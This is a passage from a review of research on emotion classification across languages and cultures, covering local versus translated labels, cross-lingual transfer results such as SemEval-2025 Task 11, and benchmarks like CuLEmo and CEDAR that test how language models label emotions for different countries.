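| English, seen in training | 32.9% | 56.1% |
| English, kept out of training | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Spanish, seen in training | 37.9% | 62.6% |
| Spanish, kept out of training | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Regional Spanish | 14.1% | 31.4% |

The model can in principle name any feeling, but it almost always fails when the right word is one it wasn't trained to give. It probably scored better on regional words because some of them also appeared in the main Spanish collection. Two larger models, Llama-3 and Mixtral, weren't trained on the posts and got almost none of the regional words right. Both date from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

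Translated posts could not replace local ones as training data. A model trained on English posts got 27.1 per cent of the hidden English words right on its first guess, while one trained on Spanish posts translated into English got 2.2 per cent. Part of that gap may come from the method, because the software translated each post and its hidden word separately, and the word may no longer have fitted the post.

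The writers supply the labels, so no annotator can misread their emotions, but the method still makes assumptions. The first searches used Ekman's six emotions, and the "I feel" template finds only people who report an inner state. A community that expresses emotion by describing what somebody did, as Lutz reports of Ifaluk, would barely appear in such a collection.

### Keeping every answer

Native speakers can disagree about the emotions in a text even when they use local labels. Jeon and colleagues asked five native speakers to mark every emotion that the writer of each comment meant to express. One comment compared something to a short episode by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. Four people marked surprise, three admiration, three curiosity, two fear and two excitement, and three other emotions got one vote each. A majority rule would keep surprise, admiration and curiosity but discard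 the fear that two of the five marked.

KOTE publishes the vote counts, from 0 to 5 for each emotion, so that users can make their own choice. In training, the team's own classifier turns each count into yes or no, and one vote is usually enough for a yes. All eight emotions therefore count equally for the Lovecraft comment, whether one person or four chose each one.

A better use of the counts is to train and test a classifier on the proportion of people who chose each label. Suppose six of ten people label a text sadness and four label it anger. A classifier that gives sadness a probability of 1 and one that gives sadness 0.6 and anger 0.4 are both right under a majority rule. But only the second matches the proportions, because the first gives sadness 0.4 too much probability.

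If annotators come from different communities, the proportion who chose each label is not enough, because a lone vote looks like noise unless the dataset records who cast it. Recording each annotator's background with their answer lets users see how one community read the text. Using ingroup annotators serves the same purpose. Dorn and colleagues did this and found that classifiers labeled African American English tweets as angry when those annotators had not.

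### What local labels cost

The main drawback is that results can't be compared across cultures. If a company finds that 12 per cent of its Korean comments express *bijangham* and 9 per cent of its Spanish ones express being *encabronado*, a regional word for angry, it can't tell which customers are unhappier. A supporter would reply that comparing "anger" in both countries only looked sound. That is a fair objection to careless comparisons, but it doesn't help a health ministry that has to divide a budget between regions.

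The work is also expensive. KOTE needed 250,000 sets of answers from 3,084 people. Collecting writers' own words, as Deas and colleagues did, is much cheaper, but it requires many public posts, which a community of 430 people will not produce. A cheaper first step is to have local judges label a few hundred texts and write in any emotion missing from the existing list. If they rarely add one, a new list may not be worth the money.

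It is also unclear whose culture a list should represent. Lutz called America "poly-cultural" and noted how much Americans disagree about values and rules. Deas and colleagues tested regional Spanish words from Spain and at least eight Latin American countries. Models trained on general text did poorly on Korean poetry from a century ago. If every difference of region, age and period required its own labels, each person would eventually need a separate list. A practical approach is to account for the differences that matter for a given use. A clinic in Bogotá needs judges who resemble its patients, and it can check whether older and younger judges disagree with each other more than with judges their own age.

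Local labels can also become stereotypes. Lutz (1990), in *Morality, Domination and Understandings of "Justifiable Anger" among the Ifaluk*, reports that the chiefs are the final judges of what deserves *song* (justifiable anger), and that their emotional leadership supports their political authority. People of lower rank also invoke *song*, sometimes to change who has power. A developer who used the chiefs' understanding as the definition would be taking a side in a dispute among the islanders, and the label would reflect that dispute as it stood decades ago.

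*The cultural construction of emotions* (2016) reviews evidence that people more often experience emotions that help them to be a good and typical person in their culture. This tendency has many exceptions, so a classifier trained to expect the typical emotion may mislabel people who feel something else.

### Local words on a shared scale

Local judges could avoid some of these drawbacks by giving each text both a local label and scores for valence and arousal. An analyst could then use the labels to study texts within a country and the scores to compare countries. This might work because, in Lindquist and colleagues' theory, the categories are cultural but the bodily processes beneath them are shared.

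A dictionary isn't enough to join the two parts. Lim and colleagues sort KOTE's emotions into 25 negative, 14 positive and 4 neutral, with compassion among the negative ones. An English annotator might label a pitying comment "caring", which counts as joy under the GoEmotions rule. Local judges therefore have to rate their own words on the scale, and even then their ratings may not be comparable with another country's.

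Lutz suggested comparing emotion words by the situations they apply to rather than by how the feelings are experienced. Researchers would ask two communities which word fits each of the same hundred events, and would treat two words as equivalent only to the extent that their events overlap. Both *song* and "anger" would fit false gossip, but only "anger" would fit the printer example.

Wierzbicka's simple concepts offer a more detailed version of the same idea. Annotators could answer plain questions about a text, such as whether someone did something bad or whether the writer wants to be with someone far away, and each language's emotion words would correspond to different patterns of answers. The difficulty is agreeing on which pattern fits each word. The anthropologist Naomi Quinn critiqued Wierzbicka's approach using *fago* as the test case, and Wierzbicka replied in *Overcoming the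 Eurocentrism in Psychological Anthropology with Lexical Universals*.

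## What happens when a model trained on one language reads another

A classifier trained on English usually scores lower on text in another language. Researchers who think emotion labels carry across cultures attribute this to scarce data. If they are right, a better model should close the gap without any change to the labels. Others, who want local labels and judges, suspect that people elsewhere judge feelings differently, in which case even a model with a perfect command of the language should keep making mistakes until it is trained on local labels.

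### English tweets to Arabic and Spanish

In an early test of this kind, *Cross-lingual Emotion Detection* (2021), Hassan, Shaar and Darwish used English, Arabic and Spanish tweets that crowd workers had labeled for 11 emotions. They translated the 6,838 English training tweets with Google Translate, kept the labels, and trained an Arabic model and a Spanish model on the translations. They then tested both models on tweets originally written in Arabic or Spanish.

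The main measure was the Jaccard score, which is the number of correct labels the model predicted divided by the number of distinct labels that were predicted, correct, or both. If the correct labels are anger and pessimism and the model predicts anger and disgust, the score is one third.

| Training data | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets in the target language | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| English tweets, translated | 48.1 | 42.3 |
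| Both | 54.1 | 51.8 |
| English tweets, untranslated, with a multilingual model | 20.5 | 26.5 |

Models trained on translated tweets reached 91 per cent of the score of models trained on local tweets in Arabic, and 81 per cent in Spanish. Hassan and colleagues concluded that people generally express emotions in similar ways across languages. The score fell more for Spanish than for Arabic, although they considered Spanish closer to English in script and culture. We would expect the opposite if cultural distance caused most of the loss, but the comparison is uneven because the Arabic model had fewer local tweets to learn from (2,278 against 3,561).

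The score of 20.5 in the last row reflects a purely technical failure. The same multilingual model scored 45.3 on the Arabic test when it was trained on Arabic tweets. The test labels were the same both times, so the gap is weak evidence about how Arabic speakers judge feelings.

The team also examined 50 tweets on which the model trained on Arabic did much better than the one trained on translations. It used LIME, which deletes words at random to find which ones a prediction depends on. Three kinds of error made up 80 per cent of the cases. In some, the model trained on translations failed to use an important word, such as the Egyptian dialect word for "I hate". In others, the two models relied on the same word but gave it different weight. In the rest, they associated the same word with different emotions. The model trained on Arabic linked the word for "terrorist" to disgust and the other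 linked it to fear, which the researchers interpret as a cultural difference. Such differences were less pronounced in Spanish. The 50 tweets were those where the two models differed most, so they may not represent ordinary errors.

Translation and models have both improved since 2021. In an autumn 2026 test by Piccolo and colleagues, which covered only European languages, GPT-6 Luna nearly matched a smaller model trained on the target dataset. The test sets were too small to rule out a gap of 0.04 or 0.05 in macro F1. Giving the instructions in the language of the text changed the results by less than 0.01.

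### Does distance from English matter?

De Bruyne, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *How Language-Dependent is Emotion Detection?*, tried to isolate the effect of the training language. They used Facebook posts whose writers had tagged their own feelings, and took 1,491 posts in each language, with the same mix of emotions in each set. They trained one copy of multilingual BERT per language, then tested every copy on the same 981 English posts. The second column of the table gives the results.

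| Training language | Macro F1 on English | Better training data |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | – |
| Dutch | 0.38 | original posts |
| Portuguese | 0.36 | original posts |
| Spanish | 0.35 | original posts |
| Tagalog | 0.28 | no clear difference |
| Chinese | 0.24 | translated English posts |
| Hindi | 0.22 | translated English posts |

The European languages did best. Hindi is related to English, unlike Chinese and Tagalog, yet it came last, perhaps because of its script.

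The third column comes from a second experiment, in which De Bruyne and colleagues machine-translated the English posts into each of the other languages and trained on those instead of posts that people had written in them. The model did better with the translated Hindi posts than with the original ones. If it simply handled Hindi badly, it should have struggled with both, so something about the content of the original posts must have made them less useful for classifying English ones. The cause could be how Hindi speakers express emotion or, as the researchers point out, what they write about. The data were also poor, with only eight fearful posts per language and some repeated fragments.

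Models also score lower when they move between collections in the same language. Klinger (2026), in *The BamNLP Emotion Hub*, tested models on 48 English and German collections and compared each score with that of a model trained on the target collection. When the training and test collections were both English but held different kinds of text, the multilingual model typically kept 55 per cent of that score. Between English and German it kept 47 or 48 per cent. Most of the loss therefore seems to occur even within English, though the two figures come from different pairs of collections. Models that predict valence and arousal kept 86 to 90 per cent, which supports the case for scales, although that figure compares correlations rather than F1 scores.

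A change of language can reduce a model's accuracy even when the kind of text stays the same. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) kept the platform and the financial asset fixed. Moving from English to another language then reduced accuracy more than any other change it tested, by over 25 per cent in some cases. Models that were given only the emojis lost the least accuracy, so the words probably caused much of the loss.

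Researchers still disagree about what best predicts whether a model will work in another language. For hate speech detection, a related task, *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) found that linguistic similarity was the strongest measurable predictor (a correlation of 0.46), followed by how far the datasets overlapped in time (0.35). That leaves most of the variation unexplained. Sun, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Cultural Similarity Features for Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning of Pragmatically Motivated Tasks*, argued that linguistic relatedness is not enough to choose a training language for sentiment analysis. They added measures of how much speakers rely on context, how they use figurative language and which emotion concepts share a word, and found that these helped.

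### Twenty-eight languages with local labels

BRIGHTER, whose texts were labelled by fluent speakers, covers many more of the languages with the least data than any of these experiments. Muhammad and colleagues compared three ways of building a classifier for each language. The table gives macro F1 scores for a selection of the languages. The first two columns are for LaBSE, a multilingual model, and the third is for Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model given eight examples in its prompt.

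| Language | Trained on the language itself | Trained on other languages, mostly related | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Latin American Spanish | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| English | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Hausa | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Igbo | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Yoruba | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Scarce data explains much of the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Another model in the study also scored low on Igbo, Yoruba and Emakhuwa (a language of Mozambique), all of which were missing from the large text collection used to train it.

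English lost 27 points when LaBSE was trained without English examples, as much as Igbo did, although English is not a low-resource language. The English texts are mostly personal stories from Reddit, almost half of the test texts have more than one emotion, and disgust is not among the labels. A model trained on the other languages was therefore tested on a different kind of text and a different mix of labels.

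The choice of model also matters. XLM-R, another multilingual model, scored 0.54 on Chinese after training only on Russian, close to the 0.58 it reached with Chinese training data. A third model, RemBERT, scored 0.25 after training only on Russian and 0.53 with Chinese training data. Both models were scored against the same Chinese labels, so culture can't explain the difference between them.

The collection's Emakhuwa texts are translations of its Mozambican Portuguese news headlines. The two sets have identical reliability scores, which suggests that the labels were carried over from the Portuguese. In the competition described below, the best system with local training data scored 0.55 on the Portuguese headlines and 0.33 on the Emakhuwa ones. If the labels are shared, a difference in how the two communities judge emotion can't explain this gap. The likely causes are the models' limited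 ability in Emakhuwa and information lost in translation.

### How far the annotators agree

The reliability scores compare the labels from two halves of the annotators and range from about 60 per cent to more than 90 per cent, depending on the language. The halves are more likely to match when there are more annotators. English texts had 5 to 30 annotators each, while texts in most African languages had 3, so the same score can reflect different levels of agreement between individuals.

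Each Tatar text had only two annotators. An emotion counts only if at least two people mark it, so the Tatar labels include only emotions that both annotators marked. This probably made the Tatar test easier.

Annotators wrote most of the Hindi and Marathi texts themselves, inventing emotional sentences on a given topic. Most of these sentences express one clear emotion, which helps explain why F1 scores are higher for Hindi than for English. Differences in F1 between languages therefore partly reflect how clearly the texts express emotion.

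### With and without local training data

The largest comparison of the two conditions is a competition that used BRIGHTER and some additional languages, described in *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025). In one track, teams could train on labelled texts in the test language, while in another they could use labelled texts only from other languages. The table gives the best macro F1 in each track.

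| Language | With local training data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| Russian | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| Latin American Spanish | 0.849 | 0.831 |
| English | 0.823 | 0.797 |
| Amharic | 0.773 | 0.661 |
| Hausa | 0.751 | 0.709 |
| Chinese | 0.709 | 0.689 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.657 | 0.508 |
| Igbo | 0.600 | 0.605 |
| Yoruba | 0.461 | 0.360 |
| Swahili | 0.386 | 0.381 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.325 | 0.210 |

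Across the 28 languages that appear in both tracks, the best score averages 0.68 with training data in the target language and 0.64 without it. In eight of these languages, the best system without that data did at least as well as the best system with it. The large losses are mostly in African languages, such as Kinyarwanda, Amharic and Yoruba.

A model can score low on a language without losing much from transfer. Systems scored below 0.39 on Swahili in both tracks, and training on Swahili labels barely helped, so transfer doesn't explain the low scores. About half of the Swahili texts are neutral, which leaves few examples of each emotion, and three annotators may not have been enough to settle the unclear texts.

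Some of the 0.04 average gap may reflect differences in the teams' skill, because different teams led the two tracks. Team Pai came first in 20 of the 28 languages with local data, but was not in the top two for any language in the other track. It further trained two models on the labelled texts, repeatedly rewrote the prompts, and combined the answers of five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Team Deepwave came first in 24 of the 32 languages without local data. For each target language, it trained an add-on to Google's Gemma 2 model on the labelled texts of all the other languages. It also used worked reasoning to generate extra training material.

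Deepwave also had an advantage that few users would have, because its training texts came from the same project as the test and used the same six emotions and the same guidelines. Someone who trains a classifier on American Reddit comments and applies it in Kigali would probably see a larger drop in performance.

Scores depend heavily on the system used. The organisers' baseline, a smaller and older model called RoBERTa, scored 0.126 on Oromo even with Oromo training data, while the winning team reached 0.616 on the same labels. *Cross-Lingual Emotion Recognition in Balinese Text* (Utama, Dibangoye and Tashu, 2026) reports a similar result on texts labelled by experts in Balinese linguistics and psychology. Several large language models answered yes or no for each emotion, then reviewed and revised the answers. They reached a macro F1 of 0.64, while LaBSE did much worse.

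### The pull towards English

A model that scores well without local data may still miss subtle differences between emotion words. Havaldar and colleagues argue that multilingual training aligns other languages with English, and that this alignment erases those differences.

They tested this with word embeddings. Two models' embeddings can't be compared directly, because each model has its own coordinates. Instead, the team compared distances. In their illustration, a single-language English model and a multilingual model place "joy" at these distances from four other emotions:

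| From joy to | Single-language model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| anger | 13.05 | 28.44 |
| elation | 9.85 | 6.68 |
| sadness | 12.55 | 28.48 |
| happiness | 2.23 | 4.25 |

The numbers differ a good deal, but in both models happiness is the nearest to joy, while anger and sadness are far away. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.83, so by this measure the models treat joy similarly. The team calculated the same correlation for each of 271 emotion words, using its distances to all the others, and averaged the results. To give the words context, it used phrases such as "I feel joy" and "I am joyful", which it machine-translated into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

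The table shows how closely each language's emotion words match the English ones. The first column comes from a separate model for each language, and the second comes from XLM-RoBERTa, a single multilingual model.

| Compared with English | Single-language models | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 |

The multilingual model mostly shifted Spanish, Chinese and Japanese towards English. Its arrangement of English words correlated at 0.76 with that of the English-only model, but its arrangements of words in the other three languages correlated at only 0.32 to 0.38 with those of the local models. The researchers attribute this to the training text, which included Wikipedia articles on the same topics in many languages. Some developers go further and train their models to put an English sentence and its translation at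 the same point.

The alignment that makes transfer between languages possible could plausibly also cause cultural errors. If a model represents a Japanese sentence the same way as its English translation, a classifier trained on English labels will give it the label American readers would choose. That label is right when Japanese and American readers agree, so the transfer looks successful, but it is wrong when they disagree.

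The evidence for the size of the pull is weaker than the table suggests. The single-language models differ in training text as well as language, and the study did not compare two English-only models, so we can't tell how much of the low similarity in the first column comes from culture and how much comes from the differences in word arrangement found between any two models. A correlation of 0.06 would mean that English and Japanese emotion words have almost nothing in common, which is hard to believe when emotion words in 2,474 languages separate by valence and activation.

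The choice of distance measure matters too. Havaldar and colleagues report that their findings held when they replaced ordinary distance with cosine similarity. The multilingual figures barely changed, but the single-language figures became −0.22 for Spanish, −0.22 for Chinese and −0.05 for Japanese. These single-language figures are probably unreliable, since the Spanish one would mean that emotions close together in English tend to be far apart in Spanish. The word list was also English, and its 271 emotions became only 210 different words in Chinese.

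### Pride, shame and the GPT models

The same study ran the inconclusive test of whether "shame" is less pleasant in English than in Japanese, and it also tested pride. Because Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people do, the researchers expected English "pride" to be more pleasant and more activated than the Japanese equivalent. They built valence and arousal axes from words such as "happy", "miserable", "alarmed" and "calm", and placed the sentences "I am proud" and "I am ashamed" on them in both languages. The valence differences were in the expected direction but small, and English pride was not more activated.

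They also tested three GPT models that are long out of date. They measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to sentences such as "I feel proud" or "I feel embarrassed" after a situation like receiving an award in front of coworkers. Across six situations, pride was not consistently more likely in English, and shame was not consistently more likely in Japanese.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 19 questions about situations that should evoke different feelings in different cultures, such as guests keeping their shoes on indoors. Researchers set the culture either by adding a line such as "You live in Japan" to an English prompt or by asking the question in the local language. Asked in English how it would feel to confront a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4 described feeling nervous but determined. Asked in Japanese, it described a fun, exciting experience that would deepen the friendship. Two volunteers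 per language rated the answers for cultural fit from 1 to 7. English answers scored highest, and Chinese and Japanese answers scored lower when the question was in the local language than when it was in English. The ratings also reflected how natural the wording was, and eight volunteers are too few to establish a general rule.

Belay and colleagues describe a 2024 study that extended the list to 37 questions and tested ChatGPT in Hausa. They object that such lists are small and that the answers were limited to pride or shame, or to positive, negative or mixed.

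Later research on models' internal representations has mostly found similarity between languages. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that language models encode emotions in similar ways across datasets that include English, Spanish, German, Italian, French and Hindi. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) mapped 26 emotions separately for English and Chinese, and found that valence and arousal organise the models' emotion space. The languages may share a core of emotional meaning, or English may have shaped how the models handle Chinese. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that five models arrange 21 emotions in almost the same way, so two similar models are less likely to differ by chance. But it says its data can't show why the models agree or what would happen with models trained on other languages.

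### How much of the drop is cultural?

Some of the losses clearly aren't cultural. When a better system scores higher on the same labels, as happened with Oromo, the earlier failure came from the system. The same is true of the multilingual model that scored 20.5 on Arabic tweets after training on English and 45.3 after training on Arabic.

In the SemEval competition, local labels improved scores by 0.04 on average and by about 0.15 in Kinyarwanda, and cultural differences might account for that gain. But a system also learns other things from local data, including the topics, the style of the platform, how often each emotion occurs and the habits of three or so annotators. The effect of culture could also be larger than 0.04, since a few thousand texts may be too few for a system to learn a community's conventions, and a large language model may already have learned some of them.

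Even if a classifier scored perfectly in every language, researchers would not know whether differences between Hausa and English labels come from the texts or from the readers, because in these datasets each community mostly labels its own texts. To find out, they have to ask people in different countries about the same situation.

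## The same situation labelled in different countries

For their CuLEmo test, Belay and colleagues put the same 400 questions to people in the United States, Mexico, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India, and then to language models. If a model's answers match the Americans' but not the Ethiopians', the topic and the platform can't explain the gap, because everyone got the same questions. When the model reads the questions in English, its command of Amharic can't explain the gap either.

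The team wrote some questions by hand, took others from the web and generated more with language models. The questions cover subjects such as etiquette, religious practice, family, food and dress. Each asks how you would feel in a situation, without using an emotion word. Native speakers corrected Google's translations of the English questions, and at least five people in each country then answered each question with joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral.

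CuLEmo's guidelines required annotators to label love as joy and shame as guilt. The second rule hides a difference between cultures that psychologists particularly expect. If people in one country feel guilty about an event and people in another feel ashamed, the dataset gives both reactions the same label.

### When most answers are "neutral"

Germany and India agreed least, with the same majority label on 29 per cent of the questions. Two pairs, the Emirates with Ethiopia and the Emirates with Germany, agreed most, at 55 per cent.

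Much of the match between the Emirates and Germany could arise by chance because neutral was common in both. The majority label was neutral for 87 per cent of the questions in Germany and 58 per cent in the Emirates. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, both would still be neutral on about half of the questions (0.87 × 0.58 = 0.50). The observed 55 per cent is only slightly higher.

The German answers are odd in other ways. When asked how they would feel if a medical school accepted them, Germans chose neutral, while people in the other five countries chose joy. Most Germans would probably feel something, but they may have been reluctant to claim a strong feeling about an imaginary event, or this panel may have answered carelessly. Either would lower Germany's agreement with every country where people chose emotions more freely, even if people in those countries felt the same as Germans.

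The large number of neutral answers also distorts the models' scores. The best model matched the German majority on 72 per cent of the questions, but a program that always answered "neutral" would have matched it on 87 per cent. In the Emirates the best model scored 61 per cent, and always answering "neutral" would have scored 58. Two small models, Ministral-8B and Gemma-2-2B, beat GPT-4 in several countries, perhaps partly by answering "neutral" more often.

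### An arranged marriage

One question is how you would feel if your parents arranged a marriage for you without your input. The table gives the majority answers to this and two other questions, alongside the answers from a 2024 version of GPT-4. The prompt specified which country the model should answer as a resident of.

| Situation | Answers from | US | UAE | Germany | Ethiopia | India | Mexico |
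|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage arranged without your input | People | anger | anger | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| | GPT-4 | anger | anger | anger | anger | anger | anger |
| You did not tip the waiter | People | guilt | neutral | neutral | guilt | guilt | guilt |
| | GPT-4 | guilt | guilt | guilt | guilt | guilt | guilt |
| Someone joins your meeting 10 minutes late | People | anger | neutral | anger | neutral | anger | anger |
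| | GPT-4 | neutral | anger | anger | anger | anger | anger |

Americans and Emiratis were both angry about the arranged marriage, while Germans, Indians and Ethiopians all answered "neutral", so the human answers don't divide into Western and non-Western. Annotators may also have chosen "neutral" for different reasons. An Indian annotator might find an arranged marriage normal, while a German one might find the question too remote to answer.

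GPT-4 treated the marriage as an outrage in all six countries, which matched people's answers in only two. Belay and colleagues print seven questions with answers. People's answers differed between countries on all seven, but GPT-4's differed only on the late arrival, where its answer for the United States was wrong. Overall it matched 25 of the 42 majority labels. Seven examples picked as illustrations can't establish an error rate, but they show that a model can score about 60 per cent while giving almost the same answer for every country.

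Merging the labels into positive, negative and neutral raised accuracy for some countries. With English prompts that named the country, GPT-4's accuracy for India rose from 0.40 to 0.58, because confusing anger with guilt no longer counted as a mistake. For Germany it fell from 0.51 to 0.48. The German errors were mostly about whether there was any emotion, and these still count as mistakes after merging.

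### Scenes chosen because the answers should differ

Dai and colleagues built a larger test, CEDAR, with 1,166 short text scenes in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. It has 14 emotion labels and no neutral option, which avoids the German problem. It also has a smaller set of scenes with pictures, on which models generally did worse. The scores below are for the text scenes only.

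How the team chose the scenes affects what the scores mean. It had GPT-4.5 turn collections about cultural habits into about 42,000 scenes, each with a question about how the main character feels. Another model rewrote the scenes to address the reader as "you" and removed emotion words. Three language models then guessed the answer for each scene in each language. The team discarded a scene as too ambiguous if all three models disagreed with one another within a language. It also discarded scenes for which the guesses were the same in every language, which left about 7,000. From each cluster of similar scenes, the team kept the one whose guessed emotions differed most across languages.

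At least five native speakers then labelled each scene. Their labels are human judgements, but models' predictions determined which scenes they saw. A classifier that fails on half of CEDAR's scenes might therefore do much better on ordinary messages, where speakers of different languages probably agree more often.

Because of this selection, CEDAR misses differences that none of the three models predicted. If all three wrongly predicted that everyone would feel happy about some custom, the scene never reached the human annotators. CEDAR also includes some scenes where the predicted difference did not appear. For example, Chinese, Japanese, English and Spanish speakers all chose happiness for receiving gold jewelry, gifts and money from a fiancé's family.

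Other scenes drew clearly different labels across languages. In one, you finish urgent work early and secretly play games at your desk while your colleagues work. The majority chose amusement in six languages and embarrassment in Japanese. In another, you eat a spicy meal that includes pork. Arabic speakers found this disgusting, while speakers of the other six languages found it pleasant. In a third, police officers leave the station without firearms. Chinese, Japanese and English speakers chose relief, but Spanish speakers chose fear.

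### How 17 models did

Dai and colleagues tested 17 models, the newest from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy on the text scenes, reported as 47 per cent, though its seven published language scores average 48. The table shows three of the models. The last column, which we calculated from the published counts of human labels, shows the score a program would get by always giving the most common answer in that language.

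| Language | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% | 54% | 62% | 23% (contentment) |
| Spanish | 53% | 45% | 34% | 22% (contentment) |
| Arabic | 51% | 47% | 50% | 22% (contentment) |
| Hindi | 51% | 47% | 44% | 17% (relief) |
| Swahili | 46% | 50% | 38% | 18% (happiness) |
| Chinese | 43% | 40% | 48% | 21% (embarrassment) |
| Japanese | 36% | 43% | 30% | 28% (embarrassment) |

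Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest English score of any model, but in Japanese it barely beat a program that answers "embarrassment" every time. Japanese speakers chose embarrassment for 326 scenes, about twice as many as English speakers (166). Models generally used the label too rarely.

Every model in the table scored highest in English, but the order of the other languages varied a lot between models. GPT-4o scored higher in Swahili than in Spanish, and Claude scored higher in Chinese than in Spanish. If cultural distance from America explained the errors, the models should do badly in the same languages. Some of the errors must come from the individual model, such as from how it uses the Spanish emotion words.

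Average accuracy can hide how a model's errors are spread across languages. *What Aggregate Accuracy Hides* reanalysed four models on six of CEDAR's languages with two new measures. The Cultural Inequity Score measures how far a model's failures are concentrated in particular languages, and the Emotion-Stratified Gap compares a model's success on one emotion across languages. Models with similarly low Swahili accuracy failed in quite different ways. A model designed for many languages spread its errors more evenly than a larger general-purpose model, although its average accuracy was lower. A developer who looked only at the average would pick the larger model, but a Swahili-speaking user might prefer the other.

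In all four models, the gap between languages was widest for happiness, even though the models did relatively well on it on average. Part of the reason may be how annotators used the word.

### Is "happiness" more excited than "contentment"?

Dai and colleagues report that models choose high-arousal emotions more often than people do. They assigned each of the 14 labels to a quarter of Russell's circle. For each quarter, they subtracted the number of human labels from the number of model answers and divided by the total number of scenes. If people put 100 of 1,000 scenes in a quarter and a model puts 200 there, the excess is 10 percentage points.

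GPT-4o had an excess of 14.2 points in the pleasant, activated quarter, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an excess of 10.6 points in the unpleasant, activated quarter. Most other models also favoured activated emotions, to varying degrees.

In the published ratios for single emotions, Claude answered "anger" 2.8 times as often as people did, which accounts for about 70 per cent of its excess. This is a serious error for anyone using a classifier to find angry customers. About two thirds of GPT-4o's excess comes from answering "happiness" too often, and it used "contentment" much less than people did for the same scenes. Many English speakers would accept either word for a pleasant family dinner, but the mapping puts happiness on the activated side of the circle and contentment on the calm side, so choosing one over the other counts as a difference in arousal.

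Several other placements are debatable. The mapping counts embarrassment as calm, although an embarrassed person may blush and want to run away. It also counts desire and awe as calm, alongside contentment and relief. Moving only embarrassment and desire to the activated side reduces GPT-4o's total excess of activated answers from about 12 points to about 5, and Claude's from about 15 to between 12 and 13. So the models probably did give too many activated answers, but the size of the excess depends heavily on how those two words are classified. Claude's main problem is too much anger, which remains under any reasonable mapping.

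The team also used this mapping to choose scenes, so a scene that one language group called happy and another called contented looked like a strong cultural disagreement. Swahili speakers chose happiness for 212 scenes and contentment for 153, while Spanish speakers chose happiness for 55 and contentment for 261. The combined totals are closer, at 365 and 316. Some of what CEDAR counts as different feelings may be different habits in choosing between two near-synonyms and their translations.

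### Telling the model which country it is in

If a model gives everybody the same answer, the simplest remedy is to name the country in the prompt. Belay and colleagues tested prompts that began with "You live in" and the country's name against prompts that left this out. They also asked the questions in the local language. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Country | English, country not named | English, country named | Local language, country named |
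|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.58 | 0.60 | – |
| Mexico | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| UAE | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Germany | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Ethiopia | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| India | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Naming the country improved scores slightly overall. GPT-4 gained at most 6 points and Gemini 1.5 Flash gained 2 to 7 points in every country, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained in some countries and lost in others. Belay and colleagues report a 21-point gain for GPT-4 in Hindi, but their tables give scores of 0.41 without the country and 0.40 with it.

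Asking in the local language often lowered scores. GPT-4 lost 25 points in Amharic. Ministral-8B fell from 0.61 to 0.06 in Arabic, far below random guessing among six labels, so it probably failed to produce a usable answer. But Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.51 for Ethiopia in both languages, and Ministral-8B rose from 0.58 to 0.72 in German. The loss seems to depend on how well the model handles the language, and is weak evidence about whether the model knows Ethiopian customs.

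Dai and colleagues tested prompts in different languages on two open models and also found that English worked best. Google's Gemma 3 was right on 44 per cent of the Japanese scenes with pictures when prompted in English, 39 per cent in Arabic and 30 per cent in Japanese. The researchers suggest that a Japanese prompt may bring out stereotypes associated with the language. A simpler possibility is that the model follows English instructions better.

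Models do not always do better in English, however. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, gave nine models the same test in Chinese and English, covering recognising emotions, predicting them and judging social situations. All nine scored higher in Chinese on average. GPT-5 answered 63 per cent of questions correctly in Chinese and 54 per cent in English, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64 and 57 per cent.

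The gap was largest for hidden emotions, where GPT-5 scored 58 per cent in Chinese and 32 per cent in English. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it. The junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the junior felt aggrieved, but the correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues are based in China, and the English version may be a translation with the same answer key. If so, the English scores partly measure how well models infer a Chinese interpretation from English text. The study did not collect separate answers from people in two countries, so its results reflect the language of the prompt more than culture.

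### Who wrote it and who is reading

An instruction such as "You live in India" gives the reader's country but not the writer's, and a classifier is usually given neither. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, tried to separate the effects of the two with ISEAR, a collection of events people reported from their own lives. They took 350 events from each of 15 countries, 50 for each of seven emotions. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, labelled every event 15 times, once in the role of a person from each country. The correct answer was the emotion the writer had reported.

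GPT-4o's accuracy varied much more with the writer's country than with the role. Averaged over all roles, it was right on 80 per cent of events from Austria and Malawi but only 62 per cent of those from China. Averaged over all writers, its accuracy was between 72 and 75 per cent in every role.

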